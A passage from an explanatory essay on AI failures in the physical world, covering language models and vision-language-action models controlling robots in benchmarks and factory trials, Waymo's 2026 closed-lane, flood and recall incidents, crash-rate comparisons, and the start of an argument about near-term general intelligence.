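*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh *x* is the average of *e*^*x* and *e*^(−*x*). A lean of 1 degree is still almost exactly 1 degree after 12 milliseconds, so a correction can be gentle. After half a second it is 3.3 degrees, and after one second it is 21. The robot hits the floor after about 1.4 seconds, before even the fastest of these models would have sent its next command.

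The researchers therefore paused the simulation of the legged robots between calls to the model. At the measured speeds, one second of directly controlled balance would take three and a half to seven minutes of waiting. Pausing gives a best case because the models have all the time they need. They still could not stand the humanoid up, so speed was not the only problem. Programs the models wrote also failed, although a program can respond in milliseconds.

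Smaller, specialised systems are fast enough for much quicker tasks. Radar Digital's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot catches boxes with AI* describes a system called Reflex, which enabled a G1 to catch thrown boxes in 65% of tests using its own cameras, though people did better. A language model that sends 0.4 commands a second will usually send none while a box is in the air for one second.

### An arm that seldom finishes the job

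Berman and colleagues left the arm simulation running while the model computed each movement, because an arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over in the meantime. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but not the objects' coordinates. It then set how far to move and rotate the hand.

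Mythos Preview did best, completing 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). Several models completed none. A model can be fairly skilled at each stage of a task and still rarely finish, because it has to identify the object, reach it, align the gripper, grasp the object, carry it and put it down. If it got each of these six stages right 62% of the time and could not recover from errors, it would complete about 5.7% of attempts. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but it made more mistakes and finished less often.

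Much of the difficulty was finding exact positions. The researchers gave the models a cursor that they could move over the gripper camera's image, and it reported the object under it and that object's distance. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and object outlines made little difference. They contain similar information, but the model still has to pick out the one distance it needs.

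Every language model also completed more tasks when it supervised MolmoAct than when it controlled the robot directly. MolmoAct is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. All the language models still did worse this way than MolmoAct did on its own. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often replaced movements that would have worked.

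Supervision did help on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of them, and Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 also did better than MolmoAct alone. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on these tasks as on familiar ones, so their acceptance was not a sign of good judgement. The exact ranking is uncertain because each model made only 36 attempts.

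### Memory, drift and invisible walls

In the navigation tests, the model set the four-legged robot's speed and turning rate while a pretrained policy moved its legs. The model regularly received a picture from a forward-facing camera. Mythos Preview's best average across eleven tasks was 54.1 out of 100, compared with 40.4 for Opus 4.6.

Several tasks depend on memory. In one, the robot follows coloured markers along a winding path and has to return to the start after the markers disappear. In another, it explores a walled area and then answers questions about the layout. Models often failed tasks that required them to keep track of locations over long periods.

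In one planning task, models had no camera and had to write all their movement commands in advance from a map of an L-shaped hallway. Most struggled at first but improved after practice runs on the same course, and Mythos Preview needed only one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs. They had probably learned one sequence of commands rather than a general way to turn a map into movements.

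In the drift test, the robot patrols four points while the software secretly distorts its commands. Small errors add up quickly. A robot that turns 5 degrees too far at each corner of a square with ten-metre sides ends its first circuit about 2.4 metres from where it began and facing the wrong way. The model has to notice that the pictures don't match its commands, then compensate.

In the invisible-wall test, the picture shows a clear path to the goal but the robot stops moving partway. Opus 4.7 scored 3%, compared with 15% for the older Opus 4.6. It gained 24 points at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn and 11 at returning home. Berman and colleagues interpret this as a change in the kind of mistake the model makes, with Opus 4.7 better at using what it sees to correct itself but worse at finding a way around unseen obstacles. But they singled out the wall result as the largest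 drop among eleven tasks, so chance may have exaggerated it.

The most useful navigation aid was a compass, a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees, information the models often lacked. It helped in every configuration the researchers tried. Adding a depth map to the picture made little difference. Replacing the forward view with one from a camera behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

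A longer history did not make up for this in the arm tasks. When the researchers kept only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, performance dropped significantly only for Opus 4.6. When they removed the very first turn, however, models forgot basic control conventions and fell into loops.

The models made similar errors when controlling the real Go2. Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can to the left of a crosshair on its camera image and treated the way ahead as safe. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards a reflection of its target table in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot. No model completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone.

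### A humanoid with time to practise

Newer models did much better in a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* They controlled a simulated G1 that had a head camera and three-fingered hands through coding-agent harnesses, which let a model write and run programs. This is closer to Berman and colleagues' programmatic control than to choosing every motor force directly.

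Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks. It could keep the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted ten new scenes per task with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor, and walking to a goal. Every other model also completed all its walking episodes. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack.

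These results suggest that a language model that can write and refine programs can do precise work with rigid objects but still fails with soft or awkward ones. They don't show that models have solved the problem that Berman and colleagues' models failed to solve, because walking to a goal is a different task from getting up off the floor. How much the language model contributed to the walking also depends on how much of the balancing other software handled. In addition, the models were newer than Berman and colleagues' and had practised.

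A language model can also direct a real humanoid when it has ready-made skills to call on. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT Astra had a memory of past camera views and a library of skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. It directed a G1 humanoid to tidy a kitchen the system had not seen before, and to fetch medicine that was out of view at the start. These demonstrations show that the approach can work, but not how often it does.

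### Learning movements from demonstrations

A VLA does not have to write a program or reason about each movement, because it has learned movements from examples. Typically a person controls a robot remotely and picks up, say, a bowl. Software records the camera images, the instruction and the movement the person commands at each moment. The network then learns to predict the person's movement from the images and the instruction. In the simplest version, training reduces the average squared error

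*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*â*ₜ − *a*ₜ‖²,

where *a*ₜ is the recorded movement at moment *t*, *â*ₜ is the network's prediction and *N* is the number of recorded moments. Some VLAs instead divide movements into tokens and predict them one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Others generate a whole path by gradually refining random numbers.

This formula does not require the network to locate the bowl. If the bowl's position varies by only about a centimetre across the demonstrations, a network that always reaches for the average position will make small errors, and the gripper may be wide enough to grasp the bowl anyway. If somebody then moves the bowl ten centimetres, the gripper will miss it.

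Demonstrations also contain few examples of recovery, because a skilled operator makes few mistakes. Suppose a VLA has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error at each step of a 200-step task. If it can correct each error at once, it averages 0.2 bad steps per attempt. If one error takes the arm somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is bad too, the average is about 19. An unusual starting position can put the arm in such a place before it moves.

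### What happens when somebody moves the camera

VLAs score very well on LIBERO when the test scenes resemble the demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of those scenes and tested ten models, including several versions of OpenVLA. Some models that had succeeded about 95% of the time fell below 30%.

| What changed | Average drop for the ten models | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% originally) | π0 (94.2% originally) |
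|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position and angle | 62 points | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting position | 60 points | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Blur and other image noise | 40 points | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Objects added or moved | 30 points | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 23 points | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Some of the changes were substantial, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away or as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A person watching through that camera would still recognise the bowl but would need a moment to work out which way to move the arm.

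A camera on the robot's wrist helped models keep working when the main camera was moved or blacked out. After the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera, compared with 16.8% for a version without one. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of a nearby object changes less. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both cameras black, success fell almost to zero, so the models were relying on what the cameras showed rather than replaying a recorded movement.

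But they seemed to have memorised where to reach. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected several models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success.

Combined changes lowered the success rate more than the separate results would suggest. If two changes act independently, the success rate with both should be *s*₁*s*₂/*s*₀, where *s*₀ is the original rate and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the rates with one change each. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's rates for the camera and the starting position give 59.7% × 37.2% / 97.1%, or about 23%. In 2,000 trials of each combination, the model consistently succeeded less often than this formula predicts. A real room can easily differ from the training scenes in several ways at once.

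### Instructions that the models ignored

Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm. To test whether this was because VLAs understand language well, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. On a group of tasks about picking up different objects, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often with no instruction as with one. Only on longer tasks did it do much worse without the instruction.

They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object, apparently because the unchanged picture determined their movements.

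This is a predictable result of the training. If a scene appears only with the request for soup, the picture alone determines the right movement, and a network can ignore the words without increasing its training error. Recording several requests in each scene would force the network to use the words. The test is therefore strong evidence that these models had memorised links between scenes and movements, but weaker evidence that VLAs can't learn to follow instructions.

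### Newer models in altered scenes

The models in *LIBERO-Plus* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more robust to changes in the tasks. In October 2026, *RoboSeed* tested a VLA called ABot-M0, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It succeeded in 96.75% of the original LIBERO tasks and 80.03% of the altered ones, without extra training on the changes. Its success rate fell more on long tasks (from 92.0% to 75.5%) than on tasks about where objects are (from 97.4% to 86.3%).

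*ΔWAM* (2026), from the same month, introduced a model that scored 87.8% on the altered tasks, 2.1 points more than π0.5, a successor to π0. The model succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in an unusual position, the change that had cut π0's success rate to 6.6%. Changes in viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult.

General-purpose models have also improved at controlling arms. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, using only colour images, succeeded 61.1% of the time on *LIBERO-PRO*, another altered version of the benchmark. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 77.8% with tools that measured distances and suggested ways to grasp an object. Flash is generally the weaker model, so the tools probably made much of the difference, as the cursor did for Mythos Preview. These scores can't be compared directly with the 5.5% from July, because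 the tasks and harnesses differ.

### Sorting brackets on a production line

Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the assembly line needed them. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

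A production line holds constant much of what *LIBERO-Plus* changed. The robot can stand in the same place each time, with its cameras at the same height and the bins and containers within reach. The brackets are rigid and come in a limited number of known shapes. Factory lighting varies little, and the wording of the request stays the same. Engineers can also train the model on this specific job. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credits a few weeks of additional training with large gains and describes only a small drop in performance when the robot moved to the real line.

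Conditions on the line still vary. Loose brackets lie at every angle and partly cover each other, so the robot has to find a graspable one each time. The order of parts can change with the cars on the line. A bracket may slip, or two may catch on each other. A fixed recording of one arm movement could not handle this variation, so the 96% result is evidence of flexibility within a narrow job.

The 96% figure is hard to judge because Google has not disclosed details such as the number of trials, the length of the task and the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the plausible range would be about 95% to 97%. If the 96% applies to single brackets and errors are independent, a container of ten would be entirely correct only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). If it applies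 to whole containers, the robot's success rate per bracket is well above 96%.

In Google's laboratory tests, success rates varied widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. This is rapid progress, but a robot that fails at sweeping nearly half the time would still need somebody nearby.

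### Weighing the explanations

Robot data are scarce because somebody has to produce them. The internet contains vast amounts of text and pictures, but hardly any of it records the motor commands that produce a movement. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* that remote-controlled demonstrations take up operators' time and wear out hardware. Simulation is cheaper, but a network trained that way may come to depend on the simulator's assumptions about friction, slack in the gears and sensor noise.

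There is good evidence that more data help. Figure, a California robot maker, tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour.

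But the kind of data matters. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes. Its success rate after camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate from unusual starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *ΔWAM* later reached 96.2% on those starting positions, partly by training its model to give more weight to errors that matter for movement. So scarce data is a good explanation for the trouble with camera changes, but better training methods may help more with unusual starting positions.

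The lack of touch sensing probably matters most for hands. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google's earlier Gemini Robotics 2 model, controlling a humanoid with fingered hands, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up threads that the hand and the bulb hide from the camera. People do this largely by feel. With simple two-fingered grippers on a pair of arms, the model managed precise insertion 89.6% of the time, so vision can be enough when the hardware makes contact more predictable.

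Sensors alone would not solve the problem. The models that Berman and colleagues tested had force readings from the gripper and still completed at most 5.5% of tasks. A better way to measure position raised Mythos Preview's success. A direct test would be to train the same hand on the same demonstrations with and without its touch readings.

Large language models respond too slowly to control a robot's balance directly, but slowness explains little of their difficulty with arms. A model that takes ten seconds over each of 100 movements needs about 17 minutes to put a plate on a stove, which is impractical but doesn't make the plate harder to grasp. Developers can also divide the work, as Google does, between a slower model that plans and a faster one that controls movement. Speed still matters when something unexpected happens, such as a plate starting to slip, and the faster model has no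 suitable response.

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use, best explains the VLA results. It accounts for the high scores on familiar scenes, the lower scores after a change of viewpoint or starting position, and the grasp at the soup when the request was for tomato sauce. This explanation overlaps with scarce data, because a larger and more varied set of demonstrations covers more situations. A factory also reduces the shift by keeping the robot's surroundings close to those in the training data.

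This explanation is less complete for the general-purpose models. They were trained on enough text and code to write a balancing program, and most can describe a room from a picture. But they often lacked an accurate, current estimate of where the robot's body was and which way it faced. A compass reading or a measured distance in plain text supplied part of that estimate without any new robot data.

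## Waymo's driverless taxis in unusual traffic

Driverless taxis carry instruments that measure distance directly, the kind of information that helped language models most when they controlled robots. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,488 such cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Carrying passengers exposes the cars to far more varied conditions than any laboratory test. Several times that year, they drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

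### How a Waymo car drives

A fifth-generation Waymo car has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. A lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching. The cameras capture colour and lettering, which the car needs for traffic lights and signs.

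Software combines these readings into a single model of the surroundings, with a position, size and speed for each car, person and cone. The car compares the readings with a detailed stored map to work out where it is and which lane it is in. It then predicts several paths each road user might take, compares its own possible movements and picks one. The cycle repeats many times a second.

When the car's software is uncertain, it can send images and a question, such as whether the lane ahead is closed, to a person at a remote assistance centre. The person answers or suggests a path. The car still does its own steering and braking, and it can reject the suggestion. This works best when the car is standing still, because at 65 miles an hour it would travel 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer.

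Waymo's system is specialised for driving and runs continuously, whereas a language model acting as an agent usually takes seconds to make each decision. But Waymo said in December 2025 that its system also includes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to help with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. It is unclear what part that model played in the 2026 incidents.

### The June recall

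In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and does not necessarily take a vehicle off the road. Waymo owns all its cars and can usually fix them with a software update. Waymo writes its own recall reports, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes, so the causes given in them are the company's account rather than an investigator's findings.

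NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

Elliot Slade, a passenger on one of these drives, wrote in posts quoted by SFist (2026) that the car knocked through cones, sped up among construction trucks and pulled away from the police chasing it. Waymo stopped its freeway trips again.

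According to the report, the May entries happened because the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software addressed both faults and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a closed area. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, starting in Phoenix.

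Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. When a confused human driver takes a wrong lane, most other drivers usually get it right. But Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one car misjudges a row of cones, the next will probably misjudge it too. The entries are therefore closer to three separate failures than to 13, but each failure can put several cars among the road workers.

### The autumn failures and California's ban

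At least eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes NHTSA's report on these incidents (26E086), which describes the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". That wording suggests Waymo aimed to keep cars away from closures rather than to improve how they recognized them. On 9 November, three cars entered freeway lanes that were marked as closed by cones.

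The dates of these events do not quite agree. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), citing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. These are probably not the three cars in Waymo's report, which dates their entry after the software change. If both were the same event, misdated in one source, there would be no evidence that the change had failed.

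If the 9 November entries are separate, the change did not keep every car out. They don't establish whether it made entries rarer. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days, but three cars at a single closure could count as only one failure. A proper comparison would require the number of closures the fleet passed correctly before and after the change.

The other event behind the ban took place on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where California Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars do this by turning on their lights and zigzagging slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which opens a gap in the traffic ahead for clearing debris or dealing with a crash. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

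California's DMV banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Its spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents followed the spring's restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the company still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

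On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet, so the cars are staying off freeways. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents. The second covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for the second recall on 6 November.

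### Why cones, gestures and water are hard

Cones are easy to detect because they are brightly coloured, have a standard shape and reflect laser light well. But a row of cones does not physically close a lane. Federal guidance allows a gap of two feet between cones for every mile per hour of the speed limit, so on a 65 mph road they can be 130 feet (about 40 metres) apart, or more than eight car lengths. A system looking for free space would treat those gaps as open road.

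By convention, the row of cones as a whole closes the lane. The driver has to connect cones that stand far apart, work out which side of them is open and remember this until the closure ends. A few cones left on the shoulder after the work has finished look much the same but don't affect the route. Judging which facts an object changes is also the harder part of the frame problem.

In a traffic break, each patrol car leaves most of the road open at any moment, and it is normally correct to pass a slow vehicle through an empty lane. But the driver has to understand that a zigzagging officer has closed all the lanes. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he stayed behind because an officer swerving with the lights on clearly did not want him to pass.

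According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared for freeways by varying the behaviour of its own car, other road users and the surroundings to create artificial training scenes, and by working out procedures with the Highway Patrol. But varying known elements mostly produces new versions of scenes that somebody has already thought of.

Hand signals are also difficult because an instruction can outlast the gesture. A red light stays red while the driver waits, but an officer may raise a palm for two seconds and then turn to face the other traffic. If a lorry passes between the officer and the car, the latest camera image shows neither the officer nor the signal, although the instruction still applies. Because of this partial observability, the car has to remember the signal and obey it until the officer lets the car proceed.

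The most important thing to know about floodwater is its depth, but neither cameras nor lidar can reliably measure it. Water 5 centimetres deep can have the same flat surface as water 50 centimetres deep. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Slowing down is sensible in a shallow puddle, but deep water can be impassable even at low speed.

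That led to a recall of 3,791 cars. Waymo temporarily kept them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Another car was stranded in floodwater in Atlanta for almost an hour before conditions improved enough for a person to reach it, according to CarScoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway*.

### Detection, interpretation and planning

Detection is registering that an object is there, interpretation is working out what it means for the route, and planning is choosing a movement. A fault in any of the three can produce the same behaviour.

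Suppose an object is in the car's lane, and staying in the lane carries a penalty of 30. The next lane is clear but may be closed. The planner multiplies its estimated probability that the next lane is closed by the penalty for entering a closed lane, and changes lanes if the result is below 30.

| | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Cost of entering a closed lane | Expected cost of changing lanes | Choice |
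|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 90% | 100 | 90 | Stay |
| Poor recognition | 20% | 100 | 20 | Enter the closed lane |
| Wrong priorities | 90% | 20 | 18 | Enter the closed lane |

The cases in the second and third rows would look the same to a bystander. Only the car's internal records could distinguish them, and even Waymo's June report links its two explanations for the May entries with "and/or", without specifying whether one or both applied.

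The evidence for the other incidents also varies.

| Incident | What the car had evidently perceived | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Unclear | Detection or interpretation of the signs |
| Coned-off lanes in May | Unclear | Interpretation, planning or both |
| Closed lanes in autumn | Unclear | Interpretation, and possibly planning |
| Flooded road | Water that might be too deep | Planning |
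| Officer at a junction | The officer's directions, until something blocked the view | Memory of the instruction |
| Stopped school buses | A bus that required a stop | Moving off too soon |
| Traffic break | Unclear | Unknown |

The school-bus fault led to an earlier recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights but set off again before the lights went off or the stop arm retracted. These cars had recognized that they needed to stop.

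The flood is the clearest case of planning failing after detection had worked. None of the incidents clearly shows a car failing to detect an object in plain view, though the Phoenix signs come closest. "Failing to recognize" a construction zone could mean that the software missed the cones, or that it located every cone but did not conclude that the lane was closed. The second seems more likely because lidar detects objects of that size well, but the published reports do not confirm it.

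Better cameras would do little for a car that drives slowly into water it has already detected. A stricter rule about water would help, but it would also make cars stop for harmless puddles.

### Cars that circle

In January 2025, news organizations reported that Mike Johns, a passenger on his way to the airport in Phoenix, had been stuck in a Waymo that kept circling a car park. He filmed himself calling customer support as the car circled. Waymo said the incident happened in early December and delayed the trip by just over five minutes, and that a routine software update had since fixed the problem. The company did not charge him for the trip.

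This explanation does not identify the cause. The car drove around the car park without hitting anything, so it perceived nearby objects well enough to avoid them. A fault in route planning is more likely. For example, suppose a car park has two exits, and the planner ranks the first higher. When the car gets there, the software classifies the exit as blocked and sends the car to the second. If the software discards its record of the blockage on the way, it ranks the first exit higher again and the car turns back.

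Such a loop would end if the car recorded the blocked exit for the rest of the trip, or if a simple counter alerted a remote assistant when the car passed the same point for a third time.

Cars can also go in circles as a group. Wilkins mentions that Waymos were "swarming" suburbs in 2026, with Atlanta the best-known example, but gives no cause. If the software that assigns waiting places sends too many empty cars to the same neighbourhood, they can crowd its streets even when each car reads its surroundings and follows its route correctly.

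### Cars that stop at dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions, some for a long time, and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up and cars waited in the road for replies. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

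In this account, the cars had detected the dark traffic lights and could generally apply the rule for them. They stopped because of a safety procedure that worked for one unusual junction but not for hundreds at once.

That can happen suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, so together they answer 40 a minute. If cars send 30 questions a minute, most get a prompt reply. If they send 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new question takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. A real queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car does not ask about the next junction.

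Hiring more assistants would let the company handle more requests at once, but a power cut, flood or evacuation can still affect the whole fleet at the same time. Letting cars decide alone at easy junctions reduces the number of requests for help, but it also removes a check that may matter when a car has misjudged the junction. The company therefore has to decide how many needless stops to accept to avoid a dangerous crossing.

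### How Waymo's crash record compares with people's

Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Potter gives the same figures, which are strong evidence that the cars are not generally worse than people at seeing the road.

An earlier study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, shows how the company compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA and calculated human crash rates from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They adjusted the human rates for injuries not reported to the police and for differences in where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious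 or worse injuries than human drivers over the same distance.

Insurance claims also support this. A study by Swiss Re and Waymo found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The gap was almost as large when Waymo was compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, so the older cars people drive explain little of it.

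Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the comparison depends on judgements about unreported crashes and about which roads are comparable. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is the right comparison for the total number of injuries, but a careful driver would be harder to beat.

Road deaths are too rare for quick conclusions about safety. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the human rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles with no deaths at that rate is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles, nearly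 five times the distance in Kusano's study.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a better average safety record does not excuse negligent driving in a particular case or a system that moves risk from one group of people to another. Road workers, for example, could face more danger from driverless cars even if passengers and pedestrians face less.

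Crash rates also leave out most of the failures in this section, such as a car entering a closed lane without hitting anything or blocking a junction for ten minutes. A crash count alone is also not enough to judge whether a car drove badly. For example, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. A human driver might well have hit the child too.

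### Safer on average, worse in rare scenes

An overall crash rate is the average of the rates in each kind of situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs. As an invented example, suppose people have one crash per million miles in ordinary traffic and five in unusual traffic, while a driverless system has 0.1 and 50.

| | Crashes per million miles, if 0.1% of miles are unusual | If 2% of miles are unusual |
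|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Driverless system | 0.15 | 1.10 |

In the first column, the system has 85% fewer crashes than a person, even though it is ten times as dangerous in unusual traffic. In the second, that advantage disappears even though the system drives no worse than before. Nobody has published enough data to fill in this table for Waymo, whose cars may be much closer to human drivers in unusual traffic than this example assumes, or may even be safer.

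Machines can have such an uneven record because their strengths differ from people's. A Waymo car's sensors cover every direction at once and don't tire, which prevents many ordinary crashes. In an unfamiliar scene, however, a person can draw on a general understanding of what police officers and road workers are trying to do. Distribution shift affects driverless cars much as it does trained robots, and rare scenes provide the fewest examples to learn from.

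As Waymo expands, the mix of conditions its cars drive in can change. Waymo first offered freeway trips to the public in November 2025, so most of its safety record probably comes from slower streets. New cities bring different weather, road layouts and local customs, and Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle", in the words of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

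Waymo can reduce the share of miles it drives in unusual conditions by avoiding places where those conditions are common, as it did with flood-prone roads in April and freeways in November. It can't do the same with school buses, which are on ordinary streets every weekday. In November, NHTSA began looking into nearly 3,000 Waymos that may still pass stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix.

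## What these failures imply for claims of near-term general intelligence

Sceptics take mistakes like passing a stopped school bus as a reason to doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI means, roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities, though definitions differ. The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires coping with an open-ended physical world.
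2. Current systems do not cope with it.
3. That gap will not close soon.
4. Therefore, general intelligence is not near.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% sure of all three (0.8³). If any premise is false, general intelligence could still be far off for another reason, such as poor long-term memory, but the failures with cameras and robots would not show that.

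### Whether general intelligence needs a body

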